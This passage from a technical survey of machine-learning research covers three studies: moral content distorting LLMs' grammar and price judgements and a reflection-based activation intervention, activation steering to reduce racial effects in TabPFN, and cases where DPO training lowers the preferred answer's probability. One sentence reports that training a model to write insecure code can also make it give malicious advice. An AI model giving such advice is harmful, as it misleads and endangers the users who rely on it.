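Accuracy and length are linked in the texts themselves, but a model can also mix up attributes that vary independently in its inputs. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* with moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68 sentences, they kept the actions and added background objects at four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

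People easily separated morality from grammar. The correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammaticality of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. A sentence about paying for clean water in villages contained a small error, and people rated it at only 4.95, but the model rated it at 9.29.

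Moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly depended on grammar or price, but moral content distorted the other ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the objects' value had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.30 with the logarithm of actual prices.

In some newer models, economic ratings were almost uncorrelated with moral ratings. The correlation was 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, while their economic ratings correlated with actual prices at 0.95 and 0.94. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the correlation between economic and moral ratings was 0.53 for Qwen3 235B, which is more than 30 times as large as Qwen2.5 7B.

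Cho and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good actions, subtracted the average for 48 about bad ones, and treated the result as the model's moral direction. If d is this direction, scaled to length 1, they changed each activation x to

x − 2(d · x)d,

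which reverses the moral component. (Subtracting it only once removes it, but this did not work reliably.) In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings improved too. This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other judgements.

The same intervention isn't a good remedy, however, because it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of moral scenarios, and Cho and colleagues warn that suppressing morality could do other damage. They found mixed-up directions both in models with only initial training and in versions trained further to follow instructions, so later training is not the only cause. They suspect that the many uses of the word "good" contribute, and that the same overlap explains why training a model to write insecure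 code can also make it give malicious advice, but they haven't tested either idea.

### Steering a model away from race

Developers can also change a model's activations to make it fairer. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tests this on TabPFN v2, which has the same basic design as a language model but takes tables as input. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting reoffending among defendants in Florida.

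The researchers ran the model on each person's actual record and on a version with a different race, and used the difference between the activations as a steering direction. They added a multiple of this direction during later predictions to try to cancel the influence of race without retraining the model. In one set of altered records, they changed only race. In another, a small language model also changed any features it predicted race would affect, as counterfactual fairness requires. They kept only the records that fitted a causal graph estimated from the data.

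The table gives the change in the average effect of race on the predicted probability, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

| Source of the direction | Altered records | Tested on infections | Tested on reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | Race only | −0.154 (−5.5) | −0.089 (−4.3) |
| Reoffending | Race only | −0.125 (−1.0) | +0.165 (−2.5) |
| Infections | Race and its effects | −0.021 (0) | −0.018 (−2.0) |
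| Reoffending | Race and its effects | −0.088 (0) | −0.046 (−0.6) |

Steering directions learned on one task usually worked on the other. Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight cases but made the model considerably less fair in the eighth. Anderson and colleagues suspect the eighth case failed because the altered records changed race but kept features highly correlated with it. More generally, they think that changing race alone can produce unrealistic records, so the steering direction partly reflects how odd the record is. This would also explain why these directions tended to reduce accuracy more.

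The records in the first two rows test an invariance constraint on race, whereas the others test an approximation of counterfactual fairness. The two sets measure different effects, so the larger reductions in the first two rows don't show that changing race alone works better. The approximation also relies on the language model's guesses about what race affects. About a quarter of the approximation's records for defendants and a third of those for children conflicted with the estimated causal graph.

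Anderson and colleagues also report that steering mainly reduced the direct effect of race, rather than the effects that pass through correlated features. Their calculation doesn't support this, because it separates effects that pass through one layer of the network from effects that bypass it. Either kind could come from race itself or from a correlated feature. They chose that layer because disabling it reduced the effect of race more than disabling any other layer did, but the reduction was only 1.6%.

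### When a preference lowers the preferred answer's probability

Adding a single comparison to a language model's training data does not always make the preferred answer more likely. Developers often train models directly on such comparisons, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models this way and found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell after a training step, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose. This kind of monotonicity differs from the lender's because it concerns how a model responds to its training data rather than to its input.

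Training can fail to do this because answers share parameters, so a step that changes one answer's score changes others too. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) shows that this can happen even in a very simple model. In its example, the preferred answer has the features (1, 0), the rejected one has (2, 0), and the score is a weighted sum of the features. We can think of the first feature as length in hundreds of words. Training the model to prefer the shorter answer lowers the weight on length, which lowers both scores.

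Suppose the weight falls from 0 to −1, and the model can also give an almost empty answer with a length of about 0. If each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, the probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words (preferred) | 0 | −1 | 33% | 24% |
| 200 words (rejected) | 0 | −2 | 33% | 9% |
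| Almost empty | 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% |

The preferred answer is now 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, but less likely than it was before. The almost empty answer has gained the most probability, although it was not in any of the comparisons.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee, local pairwise monotonicity, holds much more widely. It says that the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one doesn't shrink. Let g be the gradient of this lead (how it responds to each parameter) and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If the new comparison has a tiny weight ε, and ℓ′ is the slope of its loss with respect to the lead, then

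change in the lead ≈ −ε ℓ′ gᵀH⁻¹g.

The right-hand side is positive under three conditions:

- The loss for the new comparison always falls as the lead grows, so ℓ′ is negative. This is true of DPO but not of a variant called IPO, which pulls the lead towards 1 even if it is already larger.
- Training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that gᵀH⁻¹g can't be negative.
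- The parameters can change the lead, so g isn't zero.

The proof also requires the scores and the loss to be smooth. Large language models probably don't meet the second condition exactly, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat in some directions. The guarantee holds for comparisons of any weight if the loss is convex and training also penalises large parameter values in a suitable way. The loss can be convex when scores are weighted sums of fixed features.

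For a single small training step on one comparison, the lead grows whenever g isn't zero. The preferred answer's own score also rises if

∇s(y) · ∇s(y) > ∇s(y) · ∇s(z),

where ∇s is the gradient of an answer's score. Raising y's score directly then does more for y than lowering z's score takes away. In the example the two sides are 1 and 2, so the score falls.

Developers could guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more likely by giving every possible answer its own parameter. Bareilles and colleagues prove that this works for the scoring formula at the start of this section and for several generalisations of it. But such a model would need a parameter for every text it could produce, and comparing two answers would teach it nothing about any other answer, even one that differed by a single word.
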